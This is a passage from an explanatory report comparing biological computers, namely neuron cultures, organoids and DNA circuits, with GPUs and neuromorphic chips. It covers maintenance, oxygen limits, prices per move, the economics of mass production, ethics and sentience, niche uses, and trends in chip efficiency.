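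FinalSpark has automated more of the upkeep. Jordan and colleagues describe a pump that keeps liquid flowing under the organoids and a second system that regularly replaces two millilitres of the liquid. A camera below each electrode array lets staff check for dead tissue, contamination and organoids that have moved. Software alerts an on-site operator to air bubbles and overflows.

Infection is a permanent risk because bacteria and fungi also grow well in the warm, sugary liquid used for neurons. Zhou and colleagues added two antibiotics to their liquid, but these don't kill fungi. The tubing also wears out, and Cortical Labs replaces it every five to six months. Stimulating neurons with current that flows mostly in one direction causes chemical reactions that harm electrodes and tissue, so the Braille researchers followed every pulse with an equal pulse in the opposite direction.

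Even a healthy culture changes from day to day. Before every round, Zhou and colleagues' software had to remeasure each region's normal spike count over the length of 60 moves. In the experiments with rests, each round lasted only 30 moves. Remeasuring corrects for a region that has become more active overall, but not for neurons that have begun to respond differently to the same pulses.

Using several pieces of tissue at once makes the results steadier, as it did in HIVE, but multiplies the cost. In the Braille experiment, one organoid identified 61% of the letters correctly, and three together identified 83%.

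When the tissue dies or stops responding, staff replace it. The swap takes about an hour on FinalSpark's platform. Growing new tissue takes months, and the replacement has to be trained on any task the old tissue had learned.

### Why organoids starve at the core

Larger organoids would hold more neurons, but without blood vessels, oxygen reaches the centre only by diffusing through the tissue. The cells near the surface use some of it on the way. The largest ball that still gets oxygen at its centre has this radius:

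```
radius = √( 6 × D × C / M )
       = √( 6 × 2×10⁻⁹ × 0.2 / 0.026 ) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴ metres
```

D is how fast oxygen spreads through tissue (in square metres per second), C is the oxygen concentration at the surface (in moles per cubic metre), and M is how much oxygen the tissue uses (in moles per cubic metre per second). With the oxygen consumption of an adult brain and liquid in contact with ordinary air, the limit is a ball about 0.6 millimetres wide. FinalSpark's organoids are just below this limit, at 0.5 millimetres. Immature tissue uses less oxygen, so it can grow somewhat larger. In air with 5% oxygen, the limit falls by half.

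Once lab-grown brain tissue grows past a certain size, its core dies. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, a review, calls this inevitable as the tissue matures without a blood supply. It recommends growing the tissue in flowing liquid, which leads to stronger and more complex networks than still liquid. The flow keeps the surface well supplied, but oxygen still has to diffuse from there to the core.

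Researchers had only partly solved the problem of feeding an organoid's core by 2026. When they transplant human organoids into the brains of mice, the animals' blood vessels grow into the tissue, but a computer built this way would need a living mouse. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins grew organoids with rudimentary blood vessels of their own. Such vessels can feed the core only if they form a connected network and something pumps liquid through it.

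To match a B300 server's computation per watt, a machine with a CL1's power draw would need about 17 million neurons, even if a brain performs one exaFLOPS. At FinalSpark's density, those neurons would make up 1,700 organoids, or a single ball six millimetres wide, which is ten times the size limit. Flat cultures avoid this limit because every cell is close to the liquid, but 17 million neurons would fill 85 chips at 200,000 neurons per chip.

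### Melbourne and Singapore

Cortical Labs opened its Melbourne site in March 2026 with 120 CL1 units, which serve its cloud customers. Each unit has 200,000 neurons, so the site holds about 24 million. Electronics Online's *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne* describes the site as a prototype for testing performance, reliability and ways of operating such machines. The company also planned to compare the site's efficiency with that of conventional computers.

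The Singapore site is smaller, with one rack of 20 units at the National University of Singapore in August 2026. The neuroscientist Rickie Patani supervises the growth of the cells there, according to NUS Medicine. Cortical Labs' partner DayOne, which contributes capital, says the rack could lead to as many as 1,000 units in one of its commercial data centres. The expansion depends on technical validation and regulatory approval.

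A thousand units would hold 200 million neurons, about 0.2% of the number in a human brain. If these neurons worked as well as those in a brain, and a brain performs one exaFLOPS, the facility would do less than a seventh of the work of one B300 GPU.

Running 1,000 units would also take many more staff. If daily care takes five minutes per unit, the 120 units in Melbourne need ten hours of work a day, and 1,000 would need about 83. That is more than ten eight-hour shifts every day, unless the company automates the feeding.

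### What the machines cost

Cortical Labs' product page has a button to buy a CL1 but shows no price. National Geographic gives $35,000, and Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, which quotes IEEE Spectrum, adds that the price falls to $20,000 per unit for a rack of 30. (Thirty units at 25 watts would draw 750 watts, which probably explains most of the 800 to 1,000 watts that the company gives for a full rack.)

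Reports of Cortical Labs' rental price differ. Slashdot in 2025 and Notebookcheck in 2026 both give $300 a week. RoboHorizon's *Cortical Labs Is Now Renting Out Human Brain Cells in the Cloud* (2026) gives about $2,170 a month, or $1,600 per unit for customers who rent ten units for six months. FinalSpark's published prices for universities start at $1,000 a month for one user and four shared organoids, plus a $1,000 set-up fee. FinalSpark also offers free access for selected projects and individual quotes for companies (*Instant Access to Human Neurons*).

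| | Price | Per hour, if used without a break |
|---|---|---|
| CL1, bought and used for one six-month culture | $35,000 | $8.01 |
| CL1, bought and used for five years | $35,000 | $0.80 |
| CL1, rented by the week | $300 | $1.79 |
| CL1, rented by the month | about $2,170 | $2.97 |
| FinalSpark, four shared organoids | from $1,000 a month | $1.37, plus set-up |
| B300 at Nebius | $9.50 an hour | $9.50 |

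An hour with living neurons is thus cheaper than an hour with a B300. But these prices cover very different amounts of work.

Electricity adds little to any of these costs. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a CL1 uses about $15 of electricity in six months. A B300 and its share of the server use about 27 cents' worth an hour, or 3% of the rental price. A rival that used no electricity but otherwise cost the same would therefore save GPU customers very little. The energy savings would matter more to a country short of power stations.

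### The price of one move

The grid game allows a cost comparison on the same task. With feedback, a move takes 6 to 12 seconds, so a culture playing continuously for six months would make 1.3 to 2.6 million moves, or three times as many without feedback.

If the DQN runs on a rented B300 and takes one millisecond per move, as in the energy comparison, it makes 3.6 million moves an hour, even though it leaves nearly all of the GPU's capacity unused.

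| | Cost per move |
|---|---|
| CL1 at $35,000, one culture, with feedback | 1.3 to 2.7 cents |
| CL1 rented at $300 a week, with feedback | 0.3 to 0.6 cents |
| CL1 at $20,000, ten cultures in a row, no feedback | 0.03 to 0.05 cents |
| DQN on a rented B300 | 0.0003 cents |

The machine can keep working after its first culture dies, so counting its full price against that culture overstates the cost of a move. That method gives 5,000 to 10,000 times the cost on the B300. The third row is based on the rack price, a machine that lasts five years, and cultures that need no further feedback once trained. A move then still costs about 100 to 200 times as much as on the B300.

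These figures still favour the CL1 in some ways. They leave out new cultures, nutrients and labour in the two cases where the user buys the machine. Five minutes of care a day at $30 an hour would add about $4,600 over five years. The figures also assume uninterrupted play, whereas the 26 cultures in the grid experiment averaged about 150 hours each on the task. Even the best cultures chose the matching move only about half the time.

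A robot's owner could object to this comparison because a robot that needs only one decision every six seconds cannot use the GPU's millions of moves an hour. The owner would instead compare the prices of the machines. A microcontroller that can run the small DQN costs a few dollars, and a CL1 costs at least $20,000.

### The price of a DNA classifier

DNA does not need feeding, and its main material cost is synthesis. Suppliers price short strands by the letter, or base. The price depends on the amount, purity and order size, and is typically a few tens of cents per base for small orders. The calculations here assume 30 cents per base.

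Cherry and Qian's network for sixes and sevens needed 184 kinds of molecule to cover every possible image. If each has about 75 letters, like the weight molecules, one full set costs:

```
184 molecules × 75 letters × $0.30 ≈ $4,100
```

That would pay for about 430 hours on a B300, but one order is enough for many tests. If the supplier delivers 10 nanomoles of each strand, a 200-microlitre test uses a ten-thousandth of that at 5 nM, the average concentration of the weights, so the DNA for each test costs about 40 cents. Strands that the network needs at 100 nM would run out after 500 tests, which would raise the cost to as much as $8 per test.

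If the network could recharge with heat 16 times, like Song and Qian's circuits, the cost per answer would fall to between 3 and 50 cents. For $9.50, a B300 at peak speed could do the same 80 operations about 7 × 10¹⁷ times.

Larger networks soon become unaffordable at this price. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its weight molecules alone would cost about $22 million. Suppliers can make many thousands of different strands on one surface at a small fraction of the usual price per letter, but the strands come mixed together in tiny, uneven amounts. This is a serious problem for a network that stores its weights as exact amounts of each strand.

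### Would mass production help?

Supporters of biological computing can point out that the first computer chips were expensive too. The first batch of CL1s had only 115 units, so the price probably reflects small-scale production. Buying CL1s by the rack already lowers the unit price by 43%. Pumps, heaters, cameras and electrode arrays are manufactured goods that should all become cheaper with volume.

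Labour costs should also fall. *A feedback-driven brain organoid platform enables automated maintenance and high-resolution neural activity monitoring* describes a system that feeds mouse brain organoids with programmable pumps. It uses a camera to estimate how much liquid is in each chamber and corrects the pumps if the amount is wrong. The organoids stayed active throughout week-long tests, though these covered only a small part of a six-month service life.

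Automating cell culture pays off only at scale. According to *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, a complete automated system can cost over $1 million. Such systems are rare in research laboratories but common in organisations that store cells in large numbers. A $1 million system would cost $50,000 per unit if shared among the 20 units in Singapore, but only $1,000 per unit if shared among 1,000.

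The neurons themselves are probably cheap to produce in bulk, because stem cells multiply without a factory. Zhou and colleagues froze their young neurons at three million per millilitre, so one millilitre would supply 15 cultures of 200,000 if none were lost.

Living material also brings other costs at any volume, because larger orders do not make the cells grow faster or live longer. Neurons take months to mature, and chips bring in no revenue while their cells are maturing. If cultures work for six months after 60 days on the chip, an operator with 1,000 working units needs about 330 more chips for cultures that are still maturing. The operator also has to replace 2,000 cultures a year, or five or six a day, and train each one.

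The comparison with early chips also leaves out the main reason chips became so cheap. Engineers kept making transistors smaller, so each piece of silicon could do more work. Neurons have a fixed size and energy requirement, so mass-producing cultures would not make each one any faster.

If a brain performs one exaFLOPS and cultured neurons work as well as those in a brain, one B300 does as much as 7,500 CL1s. To match the B300's rental price for the same work, a CL1 would have to cost at most 0.13 cents an hour, less than a thousandth of what it costs today. Its electricity alone costs 0.34 cents an hour, so CL1s would cost more than the B300 even if Cortical Labs gave them away.

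Each machine would therefore need many more neurons as well as cheaper production. A unit with 17 million neurons could cost about 11 cents an hour, or $4,700 over five years, and still compete with GPUs. Five minutes of manual care a day would leave almost none of that for the machine, its electricity and ten successive cultures. Mass production could make such a unit competitive only if it removed nearly all manual work, if the high estimate for the brain is right, and if GPU prices per operation stopped falling.

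### Donors and the question of sentience

The number of skin or blood donors does not limit production, because one stem cell line can supply a very large number of cultures. Zhou and colleagues used only two lines. But relying on so few lines is risky. A person who gave blood for medical research may not have agreed to a company renting out neurons made from it. If a donor's consent turned out not to cover this use, the company might have to replace every culture from that line and check whether its stimulation settings still worked on the new cells.

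Ethical review, which GPU buyers don't need, can also slow sales of biological computers. HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research* reports that Cortical Labs wants buyers to obtain ethical approval before they use a CL1.

Sentience could become a tighter limit. There is no good evidence that today's small, flat cultures feel anything, and adding separate units does not create a larger brain. But sentience would be harder to rule out if a single piece of tissue held more neurons, had a blood supply that let it mature and was organised more like a brain. These same changes would make neurons more competitive with GPUs. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a unit that matched a GPU server's computation per watt would hold about a sixth as many neurons as a human brain.

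*Brain farming*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for rules before the industry reaches that point. The companies also expect some regulation. DayOne lists governance, biosafety and compliance among the matters it and Cortical Labs have to settle in Singapore. A legal limit on the size of living brain tissue would hardly affect a rack of 20 small cultures, but it could stop companies from building the larger ones they would need to spread the cost of life support over more neurons.

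## Narrower uses, and silicon that imitates the brain

Neuron cultures and DNA circuits cost far too much per operation to replace GPUs in general, but a partial substitute needs to be better at only one job. The main candidates are controlling robots, testing drugs, diagnosing disease and searching data stored in DNA. Such a use counts as substitution only if silicon chips do the job now and the biological machine is better at the computing itself.

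### Robots that learn from few attempts

Cultures learned the grid game in fewer attempts than a small DQN, which matters for robotics because a real robot can't make as many attempts as a simulated one. But the creature in that game existed only in software, and living neurons have done little with physical robots so far. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* cites a 2024 experiment by Ades and colleagues in which mouse neurons in a dish drove a robotic hand fitted with touch sensors.

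In the Braille experiment, a robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. Software turned each recording into pulses for an organoid's eight electrodes. The organoid responded for half a second, and an ordinary classifier on a computer guessed the letter from the spikes. The arm did not react to the guess, so the organoids did not control it.

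Three organoids together handled noisy or missing data better than a classifier that read the stimulation pattern directly. This suggests that the tissue contributed something, although the classifier may also have benefited from having three responses to average instead of one pattern. An engineer building a robot would run the classifier on the sensor's full output, which is much more detailed than the eight-electrode pattern.

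Silicon already controls robots that walk over natural terrain and drones that race at champion level, as Zador and colleagues point out. Engineers typically train such controllers in simulation on GPUs, then run them on a small chip inside the robot. For that chip, Zador and colleagues suggest the AI processors used in smartphones, which are cheap, and very efficient because phone makers compete on battery life. A culture inside a robot would therefore compete with a phone chip, and with GPUs only during training.

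The remaining opportunity for neuron cultures is in tasks that no robot does well. Kagan told Scientific American that the best reinforcement-learning software still can't go into a stranger's house and work out how to make a cup of tea. Neuron cultures can't do this either. Robot makers can also deal with scarce data by pooling the experience of many robots, as operators of self-driving cars already do, whereas cultures can't pool what they learn. If cultures ever do become the better choice for such tasks, though, the gain would come from their computing, so they would be a real substitute for GPUs.

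### Drugs and disease models

Cortical Labs' medical business has a stronger case. Kagan says 93% to 99% of clinical trials of neuropsychiatric drugs fail. Companies already test many of these drugs on neurons in a dish, but those neurons receive no input. According to Kagan, cells connected to a game differ in how they respond to drugs and how they show disease.

In 2025, Watmuff and colleagues at Cortical Labs tested this idea in *Drug treatment alters performance in a neural microphysiological system of information processing*. They gave three epilepsy drugs to overactive cultures that were playing Pong. All three drugs changed how the neurons fired, but only one, carbamazepine, improved the cultures' play. Counting spikes alone would not have revealed this difference.

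Such tests don't replace GPUs, which drug developers use to run models that predict which compounds are worth testing. Better tests on living cells would give those models more data to learn from, which could increase demand for GPUs.

### Diagnosis without a computer

DNA circuits can take molecules from a patient's sample as their input. A common target is microRNA, short strands of RNA that circulate in blood and help regulate genes. *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* reports more than 2,000 kinds in humans. Diseases such as cancer raise the levels of some and lower the levels of others, so diagnosis requires weighing several at once, which a small classifier can do.

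Lv and colleagues built a DNA circuit that used three microRNAs to recognise synthetic samples imitating those of kidney cancer patients. In *Cancer diagnosis with DNA molecular computation* (2020), Zhang, Han and colleagues trained a lung cancer classifier on a computer, converted its weights into DNA and tested the DNA version on blood serum from 22 people. It classified 19 of them correctly, which is promising, but 22 people are too few to show how accurate it would be in a clinic.

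Real samples contain very little microRNA. One of the more sensitive circuits in the review detects 30 femtomoles per litre, whereas the weights in Cherry and Qian's digit network averaged 5 nanomoles per litre, about 170,000 times as much. Most circuits therefore need an extra step that amplifies the microRNA or the output. Circuits that respond to a molecule's absence are also difficult, because they can switch on before earlier steps have finished.

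Hospitals don't need a GPU for this job, because once a laboratory has measured each microRNA separately, any computer can add up the handful of weighted values. A DNA circuit could make those separate measurements unnecessary. Fischer and colleagues use the term "transduction tax" for the overhead of turning a chemical signal into an electrical one and then into digital data, and note that this conversion can use most of the energy in some sensing systems.

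Working inside the body would be a larger advantage, since a circuit in a cell could detect a disease and respond to it on the spot. The protein network that controlled whether human cells lived or died is a step in this direction, but those cells were growing in a laboratory. In both settings, the amount of computation is tiny, and the advantage comes from the computer being made of biological molecules.

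### Searching an archive made of DNA

DNA can also store data, with its four letters standing for ones and zeros. Finding something in such an archive would normally mean reading all of it into a computer. Bee and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft avoided this in *Molecular-level similarity search brings computing to DNA data storage* (2021). They used a neural network to give each of 1.6 million images a DNA sequence, and trained it so that similar-looking images received similar sequences. To search, they:

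1. used the same network to turn a new image into a query sequence;
2. made a strand that binds to this sequence and, less strongly, to similar ones;
3. mixed the strand with the archive and pulled out whatever it had bound to with magnetic beads;
4. sequenced the retrieved strands to identify the images.

The results were about as good as those of standard search software. DNA does work in parallel here, because different strands hold different images and the query reaches them all at once. The neural network still ran on ordinary hardware.

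GPUs already do similarity search, and they are much faster at this scale. If 4,096 one-byte numbers describe each image, the collection takes 6.6 gigabytes, which a B300 can read in less than a millisecond. The DNA search takes hours. It could be useful for an enormous archive already stored in DNA, because it would require sequencing only the matches. That advantage disappears if the images are on a disk, and few organisations store data in DNA because writing it is expensive.

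### Biological Black Box and its adapters

Biological Black Box, a start-up founded by two neurosurgeons, first presented its living neurons as a potential low-power alternative to GPUs, according to VentureBeat's *GPUs go biological*. The company has since renamed itself The Biological Computing Company (TBC), as GamesBeat's *How The Biological Computing Co. will speed AI processing* notes, and its aims have changed. BASES's *Evolving How We Compute*, an event page that a Stanford student group made with the company, states that TBC "is not building a biological computer that replaces silicon".

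TBC now uses neurons to improve software. Its staff grow 100,000 to 500,000 neurons on an electrode array, send in images as electrical patterns and record the responses. They then build a mathematical model of how the neurons transformed the images. This model becomes an "adapter", a small piece of software that modifies the data flowing through an existing AI model. Yoshida writes in *Brain-Derived Computing Zeros in on AI Software* that TBC's chips with living cells "are not used for computing". The founders told DIGITIMES Asia, in *AI compute startup TBC details biological computing platform*, that the cells generate an adapter once and customers then need only the software.

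The first widely available product is a video generator called mischief 1. The Biological Computing Co. (TBC, 2026) announced in October that the generator matches the quality of Wan 2.2, the open model it is based on, but runs five times as fast. It costs half a cent per second of video, and the adapter adds less than 0.1% to the model's size. Takahashi (2026) reports in *The Biological Computing Co. teams up with AWS* that Amazon's cloud division is also working with TBC to offer its algorithms in data centres.

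Anyone can check the speed and price, but it is harder to tell whether neurons have anything to do with them. An adapter adds calculations, so it can't make a model faster by itself. The model has to skip some work. Video generators like Wan, for example, start with random noise and refine it step by step, so they can save time by taking fewer steps. Skipping work usually lowers the quality, and the adapter apparently makes up for this. In Earley AI Podcast's *Biological Computing, Brain-Derived Algorithms, and the Future of AI Efficiency* (2026), TBC's chief executive Alex Ksendzovsky says that the adapter reduces the loss of quality when TBC combines it with other ways of speeding up a model.

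Other developers have done this without living neurons, training versions of Wan 2.2 that need only four steps instead of several dozen. TBC would have to show that its adapter beats a conventionally trained one of the same size.

The company's scientific case rests mainly on four posts on its own blog:

| Subject | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | higher accuracy when images pass through living neurons first |
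| Image reconstruction | 27% better quality, and better than random networks of equal size |
| Video | an adapter with about 156,000 parameters keeps videos coherent for longer |
| Learning many tasks in a row | a rule modelled on synapses beats a form of backpropagation over 200 tasks |

The second result is the most informative because it includes a suitable control, a random network of the same size. If that network had done equally well, the neurons would have been unnecessary. But a random network is a weak baseline, and a trained one would be a better test.

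TBC's other figures are hard to interpret because none of the comparisons isolates what the neurons contributed. The figures include a 23-fold gain in "compute efficiency" for image reconstruction, a 19% gain in image quality for a model that generates Minecraft scenes, and Ksendzovsky's report that people preferred videos made with the adapter 65% of the time. When TBC announced its funding, Tom's Hardware's *Living neurons integrated into modern AI processing, claims SF startup* called the public details "too vague to properly assess". The company's patent application was still in its third round of objections in April 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Biological Neural Network System and Methods* (2026), although such objections are routine and don't show whether an invention works.

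TBC still hopes to put living cells into the computing itself. Ksendzovsky aims to do this in five to ten years, and to reach practical use in robots and other devices in ten to twenty. Until then, its products need GPUs or similar chips.

### Copying the brain's design in silicon

If engineers can apply what they learn from neurons to silicon, they may not need living cells to save energy either. Much of the brain's efficiency comes from two design features that chips can copy.

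The first is sparse activity. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and a GPU normally uses all of them for every example it processes. In a spiking network, an inactive unit sends nothing. If only 20 of the 1,000 inputs spike, the chip reads only 20,000 weights, and because a spike is either present or absent, it can add them without multiplying. Intel's Loihi 2 works this way and is idle when there are no spikes to process.

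The second is memory placed beside computation. Analog in-memory chips achieve this with memristors or similar components, whose conductances are the weights. A voltage across a component produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The first output unit in the earlier GPU example, with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and 1, could look like this:

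```
0.2 volts × 5 microsiemens  = 1 microamp
0.3 volts × 10 microsiemens = 3 microamps
                      total = 4 microamps
```

The wire carries the answer, 4, and no weight has moved. A negative weight takes a second component, whose current the chip subtracts.

In *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Blouw and colleagues (2019) measured how much energy several chips used to listen for a spoken phrase. The first Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision, excluding the power it draws when idle, and a GPU used 29.8, about 110 times as much. But the GPU was an old workstation model, and it processed one input at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused. A small low-power chip for ordinary neural networks used only about five times as much energy as Loihi.

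IBM's NorthPole keeps all its weights on the chip, next to the arithmetic units, and does not use spikes. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time* (Modha and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chip recognised 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with similar technology. IBM has also built an analog chip that has been used to transcribe speech. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio and colleagues, 2023) reports that this chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule.

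These gains are large, but most machine learning still runs on GPUs, partly because of memory. In 2024, IBM spread a language model with 3 billion weights over 16 NorthPole cards. At that rate, a model with 300 billion weights would need about 1,600 cards, but it fits on a single B300 GPU.

Another reason is that GPU operators already move less data per answer by processing many requests together. A B300 can use each weight it reads for about 470 users before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Because those users share each read, storing weights beside the arithmetic circuits loses much of its advantage. Brain-like chips therefore do best in small devices that serve one user at a time.

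GPUs also have an advantage in software. Zador and colleagues write that neuromorphic chips need algorithms designed for spikes from the start, rather than ordinary models that engineers thin out afterwards. Most developers design their models for GPUs because those are the chips they have. Analog chips must also convert their currents back into digital numbers, which can use up much of the energy they save.

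Supporters of living neurons can object that silicon copies are still far less efficient than a brain. The Braille paper notes that small neuromorphic chips draw only milliwatts, but that chips at the scale of the cortex would need kilowatts to megawatts. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, supports this estimate. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts, or about 2.3 microwatts per neuron. At that rate, a version with as many neurons as a human brain would need about 200 kilowatts.

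A CL1, however, uses 114 microwatts per neuron, 50 times as much as Hala Point. An artificial neuron is much simpler than a living one, so the two are not equivalent. But compared with a brain, which uses 20 watts, today's biological computers do even worse than silicon.

### A moving target

The B300's efficiency reflects only one point in time. The table shows how many trillion operations per joule NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs can do at peak speed.

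| | Power | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 0.4 | | |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | |
| B300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The best figure rose about 26-fold in eight years, or 50% a year. A factor of six came from using shorter numbers, and with 16-bit numbers throughout, the gain was only about 4.3-fold, or 20% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year.

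The B300 has nearly caught up with IBM's analog chip, which came out two years earlier, although the GPU's figure assumes peak speed. A biological computer ten years away would have to compete with much better GPUs. The next table starts from a B300 server and applies two rates of improvement.

| | Today | In 10 years, at 20% a year | In 10 years, at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's energy per operation | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ J | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J |
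| Brain, if it performs 10¹⁵ operations per second | 6.5 times as efficient | about equal | a quarter as efficient |
| Brain, if it performs 10¹⁸ operations per second | 6,500 times as efficient | about 1,050 times | about 225 times |
| Neurons that a 22.7-watt unit would need to match the server, if a brain performs 10¹⁸ | 17 million | 105 million | 490 million |

Today's CL1 has 200,000 neurons. Under Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the human brain, it would need 490 billion at the faster rate. Those neurons alone would use almost 100 watts, so better heaters or pumps could not make a 22.7-watt unit competitive.

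DNA circuits would also have to improve. If the server's energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a DNA circuit that matched its energy per multiplication in ten years could use only about 46,000 strands for each number, even with the most efficient reactions. Today's circuits use about a million.

The cost of AI is falling much faster than chips are improving. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If chips contribute a factor of about 1.4, the remaining factor of about nine comes mostly from better models and software. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a machine that matched a current model for a thousandth of the cost would lose its advantage in less than three years.

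GPU owners get software improvements by installing a file. A neuron culture can't run the new software, so its makers would have to find equivalent improvements. Even discoveries from living neurons can make GPUs harder to replace. TBC's adapters would do so if what its researchers learned from neurons really does make video models run five times as fast on GPUs.

Extrapolating the 13-fold rate over ten years would be reckless, and the hardware trend may slow too. NVIDIA has already gone from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, and there is little room to go lower because a 2-bit number can take only four values. Shrinking transistors saves less energy than it used to. Each new GPU also draws more power, which makes it harder to cool.

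A slowdown would give biological computing more time, but it would probably help neuromorphic and in-memory chips first. Existing factories can make these chips by the million, and unlike living cells, the chips don't need a supply of nutrients.
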